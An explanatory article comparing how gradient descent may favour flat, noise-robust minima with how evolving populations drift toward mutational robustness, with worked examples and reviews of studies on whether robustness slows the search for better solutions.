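# Does gradient descent favour flat, perturbation-robust solutions, and does that slow the search for better ones?

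## What do flat, robust and plateau mean for a neural network?

Gradient descent is the method used to train nearly all neural networks, the programs behind image classifiers and chatbots. A neural network computes its output from its input through a long series of simple arithmetic steps, which are set by numbers called parameters. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the outputs fit a set of examples. A large network usually has many more parameters than the examples can determine, so many different settings fit equally well. But adding a small random number to every parameter may barely affect one network and ruin the outputs of another, even if the two gave exactly the same outputs before.

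Evolving populations tend to gather where mutations do little harm, and this can slow the discovery of fitter variants. For gradient descent, the analogous questions are whether training drifts toward parameter settings that tolerate perturbation, and whether this drift delays finding better solutions. Both questions depend on terms that are easy to confuse, especially "flat", which people use both for a wide region of low loss and for a plateau where the loss is high.

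### Loss, gradient and curvature

The loss is a single number for how badly a network fits its examples. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, write it as an average over the n training examples:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here θ stands for all the parameters together, f_θ(xᵢ) is the network's output for the i-th input, yᵢ is the correct answer, and ℓ is a penalty for the mismatch, such as the squared difference. Once the examples are fixed, the loss depends only on the parameters. With two parameters, the loss can be pictured as a landscape in which each position is a setting of the parameters and the height is the loss. With a million parameters the map has a million dimensions, but it is still called a "loss landscape".

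The gradient, written ∇L, is the list of slopes at a point, one for each parameter. Gradient descent (GD) takes a step against it:

θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

The learning rate η sets how far each step goes for a given slope. Calculating the gradient over every training example takes a lot of compute, so most people use stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random sample of examples, called a minibatch. The random difference between the minibatch gradient and the full gradient is called gradient noise.

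The gradient is zero at the bottom of a valley, whether the valley is wide or narrow, so telling the two apart requires second derivatives, which describe how the slopes change as the parameters move. The Hessian is the matrix of these second derivatives. Its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the landscape along a set of perpendicular directions. Moving a distance s from a minimum along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λs². A negative eigenvalue means the landscape curves downward in that direction, and a zero eigenvalue means it does not curve, to second order.

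Sharpness reduces the Hessian to a single number, and researchers do this in two ways. Yoo, Song and Yun (2025), in *Understanding Sharpness Dynamics in NN Training with a Minimalist Example*, use the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the steepest direction. Others use the trace, which is the sum of all the eigenvalues, and *How to escape sharp minima with random perturbations* (2023) bases its formal definition of a flat minimum on it. At a minimum no eigenvalue is negative, so for a network with d parameters the largest eigenvalue lies between the trace divided by d and the trace itself, which is a wide range when d is in the millions. Huang and Deng describe the typical Hessian of a trained network as having a few large eigenvalues and many close to zero. If one eigenvalue is 100 and a million others are 0.001, the trace is 1,100, and 1,000 of that comes from directions that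 the largest eigenvalue doesn't measure. A training method could therefore lower one measure while barely changing the other, which is a good reason to name the measure being used.

### From flatness to robustness

Parameter robustness means how well performance survives random changes to the parameters. (It has nothing to do with robustness to altered inputs, such as a blurred photograph.) The link to flatness takes only a few lines to derive. Start at a minimum θ and add a random vector u, each of whose entries comes independently from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero and variance σ². For small u, a Taylor expansion gives

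L(θ + u) ≈ L(θ) + u·∇L(θ) + ½ uᵀH u

The middle term is zero because the gradient vanishes at a minimum. (It would average to zero anyway, since u is as likely to point one way as the other.) In the last term, the average of uᵢuⱼ is σ² when i = j and zero otherwise, so only the diagonal entries of H survive the averaging, and their sum is the trace. Therefore

average of L(θ + u) − L(θ) ≈ (σ²/2) · trace(H)

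When flatness is measured by the trace of the Hessian, it is the same thing as robustness to small random noise in the weights. Halving the trace halves the average increase in loss that the same noise causes.

The expansion drops all higher-order terms, but it was accurate for several real networks that Zhang, Li and Ju (2023) tested in *Noise Stability Optimization for Finding Flat Minima*. They fine-tuned each network, that is, trained it further on a narrower task after general training. They then added Gaussian noise to the final parameters, averaged the rise in loss over 100 random draws, and compared it with the formula. The two differed by less than 3% over the range of σ they tried, which they set separately for each architecture because the weights differ in scale. The formula might not hold for larger noise.

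A network can be robust to random changes in its weights but fragile to a change in the worst direction. A push of length r in a random direction raises the loss, on average, by about ½r² times the mean eigenvalue, which is the trace divided by the number of weights. A push of the same length in the direction of greatest curvature raises it by about ½r² times the largest eigenvalue. In the example above, with its one eigenvalue of 100, the worst push raises the loss roughly 90,000 times as much as a typical one.

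### A model with two weights

All of this shows up in a model small enough to work out by hand. Take a network with one input x, one hidden unit and one output, which multiplies x by a weight w₁ and then by a weight w₂. Ask it to reproduce its input. The output should be x, so the product w₁w₂ should be 1, and a natural loss is

L(w₁, w₂) = ½(w₁w₂ − 1)²

Theorists often use this loss and its relatives. *Gradient Descent Monotonically Decreases the Sharpness of Gradient Flow Solutions* (2023) studies the same loss with any number of weights multiplied together. *Product-Stability* (Gan, 2026) replaces the squared error with a general function of the product.

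The gradient has entries (w₁w₂ − 1)w₂ and (w₁w₂ − 1)w₁. The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, so the minima form a curve, a hyperbola, and there are infinitely many of them. On that curve the Hessian is

H = [ w₂²  1 ; 1  w₁² ]

At every minimum, the Hessian's determinant is w₁²w₂² − 1 = 0, so one eigenvalue is 0 and the other equals the trace, w₁² + w₂². The two measures of sharpness, the largest eigenvalue and the trace, are therefore equal at every minimum of this model.

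The minimum at (1, 1) has sharpness 2, while the one at (10, 0.1) has sharpness 100 + 0.01 = 100.01. Both networks multiply their input by exactly 1, so their outputs are identical on any data, old or new. Raising w₂ by 0.1 at (1, 1) changes the product to 1.1 and raises the loss to 0.005. The same change at (10, 0.1) doubles the product to 2 and raises the loss to 0.5, a hundred times as much.

The sharpness can grow without limit. At (1000, 0.001) it exceeds a million. Many larger networks have the same freedom, because they contain weights that can be multiplied by some factor if others are divided by it. Xu, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?*, prove that a broad class of such symmetries always yields equally good solutions of unlimited sharpness. This also supports an objection to using sharpness to explain performance on new data, since rescaling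 can change sharpness at will.

### A flat minimum, a flat direction and a plateau

The point (10, 0.1) is sharp, but one of its Hessian eigenvalues is zero. That eigenvalue corresponds to the direction along the curve w₁w₂ = 1, where w₁ shrinks as w₂ grows and the loss stays constant. Every minimum on the curve has such a flat direction, so its presence can't distinguish flat minima from sharp ones. The minima differ only in their curvature across the curve.

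A manifold of minima is a connected set of parameter settings that all reach the same lowest loss. Each of the hyperbola's two branches is a simple case, and the examples here stay on the branch where both weights are positive. Huang and Deng report that the minima of heavily over-parameterised networks also typically form connected manifolds, and that low-loss paths often join solutions from separate training runs. This matters for the analogy with evolution because a network on a manifold can in principle become more robust without increasing its loss, whereas a network at an isolated minimum would have to increase its loss to move at all.

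Unlike a flat solution, a plateau is a region where the loss barely changes even though better solutions exist elsewhere. The two-weight model has one near the origin, where both weights are close to zero. The output there is close to zero for every input, so the loss is close to ½, and the gradient is tiny because both its entries are proportional to a weight. The origin itself is a saddle point, where the gradient is exactly zero and the Hessian eigenvalues are 1 and −1, so the loss rises in one direction and falls in another. When gradient descent starts at (0.001, 0.001) with a learning rate of 0.1, the first 49 steps lower the loss only from 0.500 to 0.489, although the model has solutions with zero loss. The next 30 steps bring it below 0.02.

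The table compares the three points. Its last column gives the average loss after Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1, which we can compute exactly for this model.

| Point (w₁, w₂) | Loss | Hessian eigenvalues | Average loss after noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), a flat minimum | 0 | 0 and 2 | 0.01005 |
| (10, 0.1), a sharp minimum | 0 | 0 and 100.01 | 0.5001 |
| (0, 0), a saddle on a plateau | 0.5 | −1 and 1 | 0.50005 |

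Noise barely changes the loss at the origin, so in a narrow sense the plateau is the most robust of the three places, but the network there has learned nothing. The trace at the origin is zero only because a positive and a negative curvature cancel. A low trace therefore indicates flatness at a minimum, where no curvature is negative, but can mislead elsewhere. Noise of this size also eliminates the sharp minimum's entire advantage over the untrained network.

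### Why one run cannot settle the question

A drop in sharpness during training does not by itself show that gradient descent favours robust solutions. In the two-weight model, a run can start at (2, 2), where the loss is 4.5 and the largest Hessian eigenvalue is 11. With small steps, the two weights stay equal by symmetry and the run ends at (1, 1), where the largest eigenvalue is 2, so sharpness falls by about four fifths. A run that starts at (0.5, 0.5), where the largest eigenvalue is 0.75, ends at the same point, but its sharpness nearly triples. Both runs use the same method, so the difference in how sharpness changes comes only from the starting point.

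The same thing happens in less artificial settings. Ziyin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Parameter Symmetry and Noise Equilibrium of Stochastic Gradient Descent*, trained a small linear network with SGD, using two standard methods for setting the size of the initial random weights, Xavier and Kaiming. The trace of the Hessian crept up from the Xavier start and fell from the Kaiming start, and both runs settled at the same value. The initial gap can be large. For a network with 100 inputs, 100 outputs and a single hidden unit, their formulas give an expected initial trace of 1.98 under Xavier and 101 under Kaiming, on a scale where the trace ends at 2.

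Experiments with ordinary networks also need careful interpretation. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) reports that under full-batch gradient descent, sharpness (the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian) tends to rise through training, often until it hovers near 2/η, the limit for stable steps. But *Universal Sharpness Dynamics in Neural Network Training* (2023) reports that how sharpness changes depends heavily on the initial weights and on how the network scales them, and that it falls early in some networks but not in others. According to *A Journey to the Edge of Stability* (2026), the rise appears only when sharpness finally settles above its starting level.

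Sharpness can fall late in training merely because the loss is falling, even if gradient descent has no preference for robust solutions. Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, a penalty that shrinks toward zero as the network grows more confident in the right answer but never reaches zero. Gan notes that for a simple classifier whose classes a straight boundary can separate, the minimum then lies at infinity, where the curvature vanishes. For example, the penalty log(1 + e^(−z)), where z measures confidence in the correct class, has a second derivative of about 0.105 at z = 2 and about 0.00005 at z = 10.

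Whether training favours robustness has to be tested among equally good solutions. When a run moves from a bad, sharp setting to a good, flat one, the lower loss is enough to explain the move, even if robustness had no influence. Xu and colleagues write the sharpness of a learned solution as the minimum that any solution to the task must have, plus an excess that depends on the training method. Only the excess can be evidence of a preference. In the two-weight model the minimum is 2, because w₁² + w₂² can never be less than 2w₁w₂. The solution (1, 1) has no excess, and (10, 0.1) has an excess of 98.01. A fair test either looks at where on the manifold a method ends up from many starting points, or holds the start fixed and changes one ingredient of training, such as the gradient noise.

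### Two senses of "better"

The question of whether a pull toward robustness slows the search for better solutions also requires a definition of "better". A better solution can mean one with lower training loss or one that performs better on new data. Performance on new data is generally what people care about in a network, and researchers estimate it with a test set of examples kept out of training.

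Zhang and colleagues report a case where the solution that did worse on the training data did better on the test data. They fine-tuned an image classifier to recognise types of aircraft, once with ordinary SGD and once with a method that averages gradients at randomly shifted parameters in order to find flatter regions. SGD classified 100.0% of the training images and 59.8% of the test images correctly, while the noise-based method classified 95.8% and 62.3% correctly. On a set of retina scans, both methods reached 100.0% in training, but the noise-based method scored 66.6% on the test images, compared with 61.7% for SGD.

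Greater robustness is also not an improvement in itself under either meaning, because (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) have the same training loss and perform equally on every possible test. Whether a method is slow also depends on which meaning is used, since a method that reduces the training loss slowly may still reach good performance on new data quickly.

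## Why do evolving populations drift toward mutational robustness?

Many genetic sequences, or genotypes, can produce the same working molecule or organism and so have the same fitness, meaning the same expected number of offspring. Biologists call a set of such genotypes a neutral network (unrelated to artificial neural networks) if single mutations connect them. A population can move through a neutral network without changing its fitness, much as the two-weight model can move along its manifold of minima, w₁w₂ = 1, without changing its loss.

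The members of a neutral network can still differ in mutational robustness, the share of a genotype's possible single mutations that leave its fitness unchanged. Ciliberti, Martin and Wagner (2007), in *Robustness Can Evolve Gradually in Complex Regulatory Gene Networks with Varying Topology*, found very large differences in a model of gene circuits, in which genes switch one another on and off. They called a circuit viable if it reached a required pattern of gene activity. With 20 genes, fewer than one random circuit in a hundred million was viable. In a five-gene version, a random walk that changed one interaction at a time and never left the viable set visited all 37,338 viable circuits, so none was isolated. In a sample of 10,000 viable 20-gene circuits, the most robust tolerated 98% of single changes and the least robust about 0.3%.

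### Where a large population settles

In *Neutral Evolution of Mutational Robustness* (1999), van Nimwegen, Crutchfield and Huynen worked out how a population spreads over such a network. In their model, all genotypes on the network have equal fitness and all others have much lower fitness. The population has a fixed size M, and each offspring carries one random mutation with probability μ.

Suppose a genotype has three positions, each either 0 or 1, and only 000, 001, 010 and 100 work. All three mutations of 000 are harmless, so its robustness is 100%. Each of the other three working genotypes has only one harmless mutation, back to 000, so its robustness is one third. The unweighted average over the four genotypes is 50%.

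Suppose a very large population starts with a quarter on each working genotype, and 30% of offspring mutate. 000 loses 30% of its offspring to mutation but gains the same number back, because a third of the mutants from each of its three neighbours are 000. The other genotypes also lose 30%, but each gains back only a third of that, since 000 is its only working neighbour. The rest of their mutants don't work, so they die out. After one generation, 000 makes up 29.4% of the survivors. Its share keeps rising until it settles at 36.6%, when the population's average robustness is 57.7%.

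The general result follows from the same bookkeeping. Let P_s be the share of the population on genotype s, and K the number of possible single mutations. When the shares have stopped changing,

P_s = c · [(1 − μ) P_s + (μ/K) · (sum of P_t over the neutral neighbours t of s)]

where c is the factor by which reproduction makes up for the mutants that died. Rearranging gives

sum of P_t over the neutral neighbours of s = ρ · P_s

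with the same number ρ for every genotype. This is an eigenvalue equation for the network's adjacency matrix, which has a 1 wherever two genotypes are one mutation apart and a 0 everywhere else. Only the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue has all its entries positive, as population shares must be, so ρ is the largest eigenvalue. Adding up the equation over all genotypes then counts each P_t once for every neutral neighbour that t has. The total on the left is therefore the population's average number of neutral neighbours, and the total on the right is ρ.

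In the example, ρ is √3, or about 1.73, and dividing it by the three possible mutations gives the 57.7% again. The largest eigenvalue of a connected network is at least the plain average number of neighbours, and the two are equal only when every genotype has the same number of neighbours. The mutation rate doesn't appear in the result. With a lower mutation rate, a large enough population still reaches the same distribution, but more slowly.

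A genotype's share of the population depends on both its own robustness and how well connected its neighbours are. *Neutral quasispecies evolution and the maximal entropy random walk* (Smerlak, 2021) illustrates this with four-letter English words, where a mutation changes one letter and only meaningful words survive. SAYS and SEED both have 21 neutral neighbours, but at equilibrium SAYS is 10,000 times as common because it lies in a much better connected part of the network. Of the 2,268 words in the main network, 420 make up 90% of the population.

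### Why the effect vanishes in small populations

The product Mμ is the number of new mutants per generation. If it is far below 1, the whole population has the same genotype nearly all the time. A new mutant is either harmful and dies out, or neutral and has a probability of 1/M of eventually replacing the rest of the population. A harmful mutation therefore has almost no effect on the population, which keeps its current genotype.

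In the three-position example, a population on 001 is then as likely to move to 000 in a given generation as a population on 000 is to move to 001. In the long run, a population spends equal time on all four genotypes, because fragile genotypes are harder to reach but also harder to leave. Its average robustness is therefore the unweighted average of the four, 50%.

Van Nimwegen and colleagues tested both regimes in simulations of RNA, a molecule that folds into a shape according to its sequence. Their neutral network contained 51,028 18-letter sequences that fold into the same shape. Of the 54 possible single mutations to each sequence, an average of 12.0 were neutral, with a range from 1 to 24. The largest eigenvalue predicted an average of 15.7 for a large population. Populations of 10,000 reached this value whether they had to rise from a starting sequence with 5 neutral neighbours or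 fall from one with 24. Similarly, the sharpness of the neural networks in the last section rose or fell to the same level from different initial weights.

The simulated average stayed near 12.0 when Mμ was below 1 and reached 15.7 only at about Mμ = 500. Theorists usually say the effect requires Mμ well above 1. In this case, a population with Mμ just above 1 would have gained only part of the extra robustness. The full gain was 31%, which raised the neutral share of mutations from about 22% to 29%. The increase from 12.0 to 15.7 is modest compared with the network's full range of 1 to 24.

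### Survival of the flattest

All the genotypes in a neutral network are equally fit, so the robust ones are no less fit than the others. If mutations are frequent enough, flat genotypes, which have low fitness and high robustness, can also outcompete fitter but more fragile ones (Franklin, LaBar and Adami, 2019, *Mapping the Peaks*). This effect is known as survival of the flattest, after work in 2001 by Wilke and colleagues with digital organisms, small computer programs that copy themselves with errors and compete with one another.

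Bull, Meyers and Lachmann (2005), in *Quasispecies Made Simple*, explain the switch by multiplying a genotype's fitness by the share of its offspring that escape harmful mutation. Write w for the fitness, U for the chance that an offspring carries a mutation, and ν for the neutral share of mutations. If neutral mutants keep their parent's fitness and robustness, and harmful mutants leave no descendants, the type multiplies each generation by

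w(1 − U(1 − ν))

A sharp type with w = 1.2 and ν = 0.2 has a growth factor of 1.2 − 0.96U, and a flat type with w = 1.0 and ν = 0.8 has a growth factor of 1.0 − 0.2U. The two are equal when U = 0.2/0.76, or about 0.26.

| Chance of a mutation, U | Growth of the sharp type | Growth of the flat type |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 0.98 |
| 0.26 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 0.72 | 0.90 |

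At U = 0.5 the flat type grows 1.25 times as fast. If the two types start in equal numbers, it makes up about 99% of the population after 20 generations. This outcome depends only on how the two growth factors compare. Bull and colleagues stress that extinction is a separate question, which depends on whether a type leaves fewer than one surviving offspring per parent. Equal fitness is a special case in the formula, because if both types had w = 1.0, the flat one would grow faster at any mutation rate above zero.

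A similar calculation exists for genotypes that vary continuously, which makes them more like the parameters of a neural network. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, gives it as background to a model of AI systems that design their successors. The fitness landscape is a single bell-shaped peak of height f_max and width s in d dimensions, and each mutation shifts the genotype by Gaussian noise of width σ. With r = σ²/s², the population's long-run growth factor is

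f_max · [2 / (2 + r + √(r² + 4r))]^(d/2)

A peak of height 2 that is only as wide as a typical mutation (r = 1) gives faster growth in one dimension than a peak of height 1 that is ten times as wide (r = 0.01), at 1.24 against 0.95. In two dimensions the tall peak gives slower growth, at 0.76 against 0.90, and in twenty dimensions it gives about 0.0001 against 0.37. Because the exponent contains d, narrowness reduces growth much more when mutation acts on many traits at once.

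Harris cites virus experiments by Sanjuán and colleagues in 2007 as support for the prediction that types on broad peaks can outcompete fitter ones. A fitter type may still persist if it can become more robust on its own peak. *The Role of Pleiotropy and Epistasis on Evolvability and Robustness* describes simulated organisms on a two-peaked landscape, where the interactions between genes could evolve. When mutations affected fewer traits and depended less on one another, the organisms became more robust and could stay on the higher peak at higher mutation rates.

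### A laboratory test with proteins

In *Evolution favors protein mutational robustness in sufficiently large populations*, Bloom, Lu and colleagues (2007) tested the effect of population size with cytochrome P450, an enzyme they produced in bacteria. All populations started from the same gene, and each round of copying introduced about 1.4 mutations per gene. A mutant passed if it kept at least 75% of the original enzyme's activity, and extra activity gave no further advantage.

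In the large population, the team tested 435 mutants every generation, and all that passed contributed equally to the next. Each small population held a single sequence. The team tested one mutant of it per generation and kept the previous sequence if the mutant failed. They ran 22 small populations for 25 generations and one large population for 15. At the end, 50% of new mutants from the large population still worked, compared with 39% from the small ones, each with an uncertainty of about two percentage points.

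The gap arose mainly because the small populations, each a single sequence, lost robustness. Of the starting gene's mutants, 48% worked. The large population barely improved on that, while the small ones fell to 43% after five generations and 39% after fifteen. The starting gene had already evolved for 16 generations under a procedure similar to the large population's, so it had probably gained most of the robustness that a large population provides. Starting from a fragile protein would have tested more directly whether large populations gain robustness. The large population was also run only once, although Bloom and colleagues argue that evolution at this size is close to deterministic, and its robustness stayed between 45% and 52% throughout.

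The experiment also supports a physical explanation. A protein needs a minimum stability to hold its shape and work. Extra stability doesn't make it work better, but it lets the protein keep working after mutations that destabilise it slightly. Proteins from the large population were more stable, as the theory predicts.

### Recent theory

Randomness in selection can push populations toward flat regions in another way. Ferretti, Kardar and Murugan (2025), in *Learning to generalize in evolution through annealed population heterogeneity*, let every individual draw one environment at random in each generation, as antibodies in the same body might meet different antigens. A genotype that thrives in some environments and fails in others leaves a more variable number of offspring. To a first approximation, this makes a population of size N behave like one of size

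N_eff = N / (1 + V/f²)

where f is the mean fitness across environments and V is the variance, both averaged over the population. If V equals f², the effective size is half the real one, and random fluctuations are correspondingly stronger. A population of variable genotypes therefore tends to fluctuate out of its current state, while a population of reliable genotypes stays put for longer.

In simulations with 128 individuals and genotypes of eight positions, this shifted populations toward reliable genotypes, even though these had lower average fitness. Those genotypes were also flatter, meaning that mutations changed their average fitness less. In this model, fitness happens to vary least between environments in the flat regions. The equations don't favour flatness itself, so the result might not carry over to landscapes where flat regions lack this property. Ferretti and colleagues compare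 their random environments to the minibatches of SGD. Their effect was clearest at intermediate population sizes, whereas the one that van Nimwegen and colleagues found grows with population size until it levels off, so the two have different causes.

In August 2026 the Technion, an Israeli university, announced a study by Razi Fachar Eldeen and Naama Brenner in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. According to the announcement, *The Flat Side of Evolution*, when equally fit paths are available, populations drift deterministically toward flatter regions, and differences in curvature cause this drift. The 1999 theory already implied that large populations don't move purely at random among equally fit genotypes, though the announcement presents the finding as a surprise. A second-hand news report, 24tv.ua's *Ошибался ли Дарвин*, describes the evidence as a computer simulation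 over hundreds of generations. The announcement gives no population sizes, mutation rates or effect sizes, so it is hard to tell when the drift would be strong enough to matter.

### What the drift depends on

A large population can drift toward more robust parts of the network only if mutants pass on their new genotypes. Mutants also have to land near their parents. If the surviving mutants in the three-position example landed on a random working genotype instead of a neighbouring one, all four genotypes would gain mutants at the same rate, and the average robustness would go back to 50%.

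The drift also depends on what happens after a harmful mutation. In a large population, the damaged lineage dies out and the offspring of others replace it, so fragile genotypes become rarer. A single lineage that returns to its previous state after each failure faces no such competition, so it does not drift. But a single lineage can drift if it moves to a random working neighbour at every step and never spends time on failed attempts. In the example, such a lineage spends half its time on 000, and its average robustness is 67%, higher than the large population's.

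Ordinary gradient descent trains one set of parameters, with no competing lineages. The random part of an SGD step persists, since the next step starts where the last one ended, but a step that raises the loss doesn't remove the network from a population. Later gradients usually lower the loss again. (Evolution strategies, which score many random perturbations of the parameters, are closer to biological selection.) If ordinary training drifts toward flat minima, the cause must be how its steps interact with the curvature of the loss.

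## Does mutational robustness slow evolutionary search?

Robustness reduces a single genotype's evolvability, its capacity to produce useful new heritable variants. The more neutral neighbours a genotype has, the fewer of its mutations can lead to anything better. If the same were true of populations, the drift toward robust genotypes would slow the search for fitter variants. But a population searches from many genotypes at once, and robustness also affects how widely it can spread.

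### A search without selection for robustness

In *Will selection for mutational robustness significantly retard evolutionary innovation on neutral networks?*, Bullock tested the argument directly. He compared a standard genetic algorithm, which searches by copying, mutating and selecting candidate solutions, with a version he had made immune to selection for robustness.

Both programs start with identical genotypes on a neutral network. They fill each place in the next generation by copying a random parent on the network and, half the time, changing one position in the copy. In the genetic algorithm, a mutant that falls off the network takes up a place but can't reproduce, so fragile parents leave fewer descendants. The other program, which Bullock calls a plateau crawler, records the failed mutant and replaces it with an exact copy of the parent. Fragile parents are therefore at no disadvantage,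 and in the long run the crawler should spend equal time at every genotype on the network.

Bullock scored the programs by how many different off-network genotypes they generated, and how early. None of these genotypes was fitter, so the score is a proxy for useful discoveries. It relies on the assumption that a program that finds more new genotypes will also find more good ones.

On a deliberately simple problem, the crawler found more off-network genotypes on average than the genetic algorithm over 500 runs of 100 generations. Each genotype was a string of 100 bits, and it was fit if more than 50 of them were ones. A genotype with exactly 51 ones falls off the network if it loses any of them, so 51 of its 100 possible mutations count as discoveries. Genotypes with more ones can't fall off in a single mutation, so all discoveries come from those with exactly 51, which make up about 17% of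 the network. The crawler spread almost evenly over the network, while the genetic algorithm mostly avoided these genotypes.

On RNA folding, by contrast, the genetic algorithm made slightly more discoveries on average than the other program. Bullock ran both programs for 100 generations from each of 100 random sequences, all 100 letters long, and counted sequences that folded into a different shape as discoveries. The genetic algorithm also visited more genotypes on the network and repeated off-network sequences less often.

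The crawler loses time because it stays long at fragile genotypes. Suppose 99 of a genotype's 100 possible mutations are harmful and one is neutral. A single lineage can leave only through the neutral mutation, and each harmful mutation is equally likely to come up before or after it. On average, the lineage therefore makes 99 failed attempts before it leaves but finds only 49.5 different harmful variants, so half of its failed attempts are repeats. If only 50 of the 100 mutations are harmful, the lineage makes one failed attempt on average, and repeats are rare. The genetic algorithm spends less time at fragile genotypes.

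Bullock then used artificial landscapes to test when each program does better. He first gave every new genotype the same chance of being neutral, so that no region was more robust than another on average. The genetic algorithm led across the range he tried, although the two were close at the extremes. He then made robust genotypes increasingly likely to have robust neighbours. Both programs found less as this clustering increased, but the drop was larger for the genetic algorithm, and the crawler led over most of the range.

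Selection for robustness therefore slowed discovery when robust genotypes formed large regions with few new variants nearby. Bullock calls the results preliminary. The runs were short, and half of all offspring were unmutated copies, which weakens selection for robustness. A higher mutation rate might have hurt the genetic algorithm more.

### Evidence that robustness slows the search

A population can also get stuck because some outcomes are much easier to reach by mutation than others. In *The Ascent of the Abundant*, Cowperthwaite, Economo and colleagues (2008) studied this in short RNA molecules, for which they could compute the shape of every possible sequence. The 16.8 million sequences of 12 letters fold into only 59 shapes. Some shapes are abundant, with more than 100,000 sequences each, while others have only a few hundred. Mutations produce abundant shapes more often than rare ones,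 and most mutations that change an abundant shape lead to another abundant shape.

Cowperthwaite and colleagues simulated 2,400 populations of 1,000 molecules, which evolved for up to a million generations toward a target shape. A molecule's fitness depended on how closely its shape resembled the target. Populations reached abundant targets much more often than rare ones. In the runs that failed, the target shape had never appeared, and the populations consisted mostly of shapes more abundant than the target. They conclude that neutrality may act as a trap.

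This trap differs from the drift toward robustness. The main simulations had only 0.3 new mutants per generation, too few for robust genotypes to gain much advantage (although two sets of runs with 5 and 25 mutants per generation gave similar results). The populations were stuck because mutation kept producing the same abundant shapes, so better ones never appeared for selection to favour. The abundance of the starting shape had no effect on success, which is surprising if large neutral networks slow the search. However, a population may pass through many shapes along the way, so the effect of its starting shape might soon fade.

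Another possible cost is that a population may take a long time to spread into the robust part of its network. Blundell, Gallagher and Fink (2012), in *Regular neutral networks outperform robust ones*, measure this with a quantity they call regularity. Take one population spread evenly over a network and another of the same size that already has its long-run distribution. The evenly spread population loses more offspring to harmful mutations at first, so it ends up smaller by a factor q, the regularity. Once the early losses are over, its average size is

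N(t) = N(0) · q · hᵗ

where h is the long-run growth factor per generation. For the three-position example in the last section, q is 0.93, so the early losses cost about 7% of the population.

The disadvantage can be larger. Blundell and colleagues simulated a contest between two shapes of a ribozyme, an RNA molecule that speeds up a chemical reaction. One had robustness 0.46 and regularity 0.67, and the other had robustness 0.33 and regularity 0.97. With equal fitness and a 10% chance of mutation, their growth factors are 0.946 and 0.933, and the formula predicts that the less robust shape will lead for about the first 27 generations. When each population of 500 began from a single random genotype, the less robust shape won 10 of 100 contests. Once both had reached their long-run distributions, the more robust shape won every time.

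Robust networks are not slower as a group, despite the paper's title. Blundell and colleagues found no correlation between robustness and regularity in thousands of random networks, and could construct networks with almost any combination of the two. They measured how fast a population grows, which is different from how fast it finds something fitter.

The clearest evidence that short-term protection can block long-term progress concerns the mutation rate. Lenski, Barrick and Ofria (2006), in *Balancing Robustness and Evolvability*, count accurate copying as a form of robustness because it protects offspring by reducing mutations. They point out that it must also reduce the supply of beneficial mutations. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured the size of this disadvantage with digital organisms. They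 first held the mutation rate fixed at each of 15 values for about 15,000 generations. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per genome per generation.

They then let the mutation rate evolve. It settled far below 4.6, whether it started above or below that value. Average log fitness reached 14.45 at the best fixed rate, but only 4.61 when the rate evolved from a high starting value and 1.23 when it evolved from a low one. Short-term competition explains the difference. In all 50 contests between otherwise identical organisms, those that never mutated eliminated those with the best long-term rate within 40 generations.

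On simple landscapes with no fitness valley, or only a narrow one, the evolved mutation rates were close to the best rate. With wider valleys they were far below it, because organisms with low mutation rates had more time to take over before any organism reached the higher peak. A test of this explanation used a landscape where the best rate was 0.24. When all organisms began on the lower peak, those with a rate of 0.06 took over in 24 of 250 contests. When one organism with the higher rate began on the far side of the valley, the low-rate organisms never took over.

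These populations evolved lower mutation rates, which is different from moving to a more robust part of a neutral network. A low mutation rate slows both the discovery of better variants and movement through neutral ones, whereas a robust region makes neutral movement easier. The experiment shows that selection can favour protection from mutations even when this slows the discovery of better variants, but the effect may differ in size for mutational robustness.

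### Evidence that robustness helps

A robust genotype has few new variants one mutation away, but a robust shape can have many. Wagner (2008), in *Robustness and evolvability*, measured both in RNA sequences of 30 letters. He defined a sequence's evolvability as the number of different new shapes among its single mutants, and found that more robust sequences had lower evolvability (rank correlation −0.64). He defined a shape's robustness as the average robustness of all the sequences that fold into it (its neutral network), and its evolvability as the number of different new shapes one mutation away from any of them. More robust shapes had higher evolvability (rank correlation 0.55).

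The correlation changes sign because robust shapes tend to have much larger networks, and different sequences on a network mostly have different new shapes next to them. Having more sequences to search from outweighs finding fewer new shapes around each one. But Wagner could not search whole networks, so he counted the new shapes around 100 sequences and multiplied that count by the original shape's frequency. Since common shapes are also more robust, part of the correlation comes from that multiplication.

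His population simulations avoid this problem. He started populations of 500 identical sequences on two networks, one about a thousand times as large as the other, and removed any mutant that left its network. After ten generations, the populations with the more robust shape could reach an average of 2,118 different new shapes with one mutation, compared with 874 for the others. Fewer of their mutants had died, so they had spread further. The more robust shape also led to more variants over time in small populations with few mutations, which do not drift toward robust genotypes.

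Partha and Raman (2014), in *Revisiting Robustness and Evolvability*, repeated the analysis with more realistic mutations, in which some changes between RNA letters are more common than others. The correlation for shapes stayed positive but fell from 0.68 with equal mutation probabilities to 0.49 with realistic ones and 0.39 with extreme ones.

Being able to reach more variants does not guarantee finding a particular one. Wagner also ran random walks from one shape to a chosen target and found almost no relation between the length of the walk and the robustness of the starting sequence or shape. The typical walk passed through 63 other shapes, so the starting point hardly mattered. This agrees with the simulations by Cowperthwaite and colleagues, where the abundance of the starting shape made no difference. In both studies, the abundance of the target mattered more. Wagner and Cowperthwaite's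 group differ mainly in what they count as evolvability. *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms* (2008) calls a system evolvable if genetic change can improve its survival and reproduction, which is a stricter requirement than producing many new shapes.

### When some robustness shortens the wait

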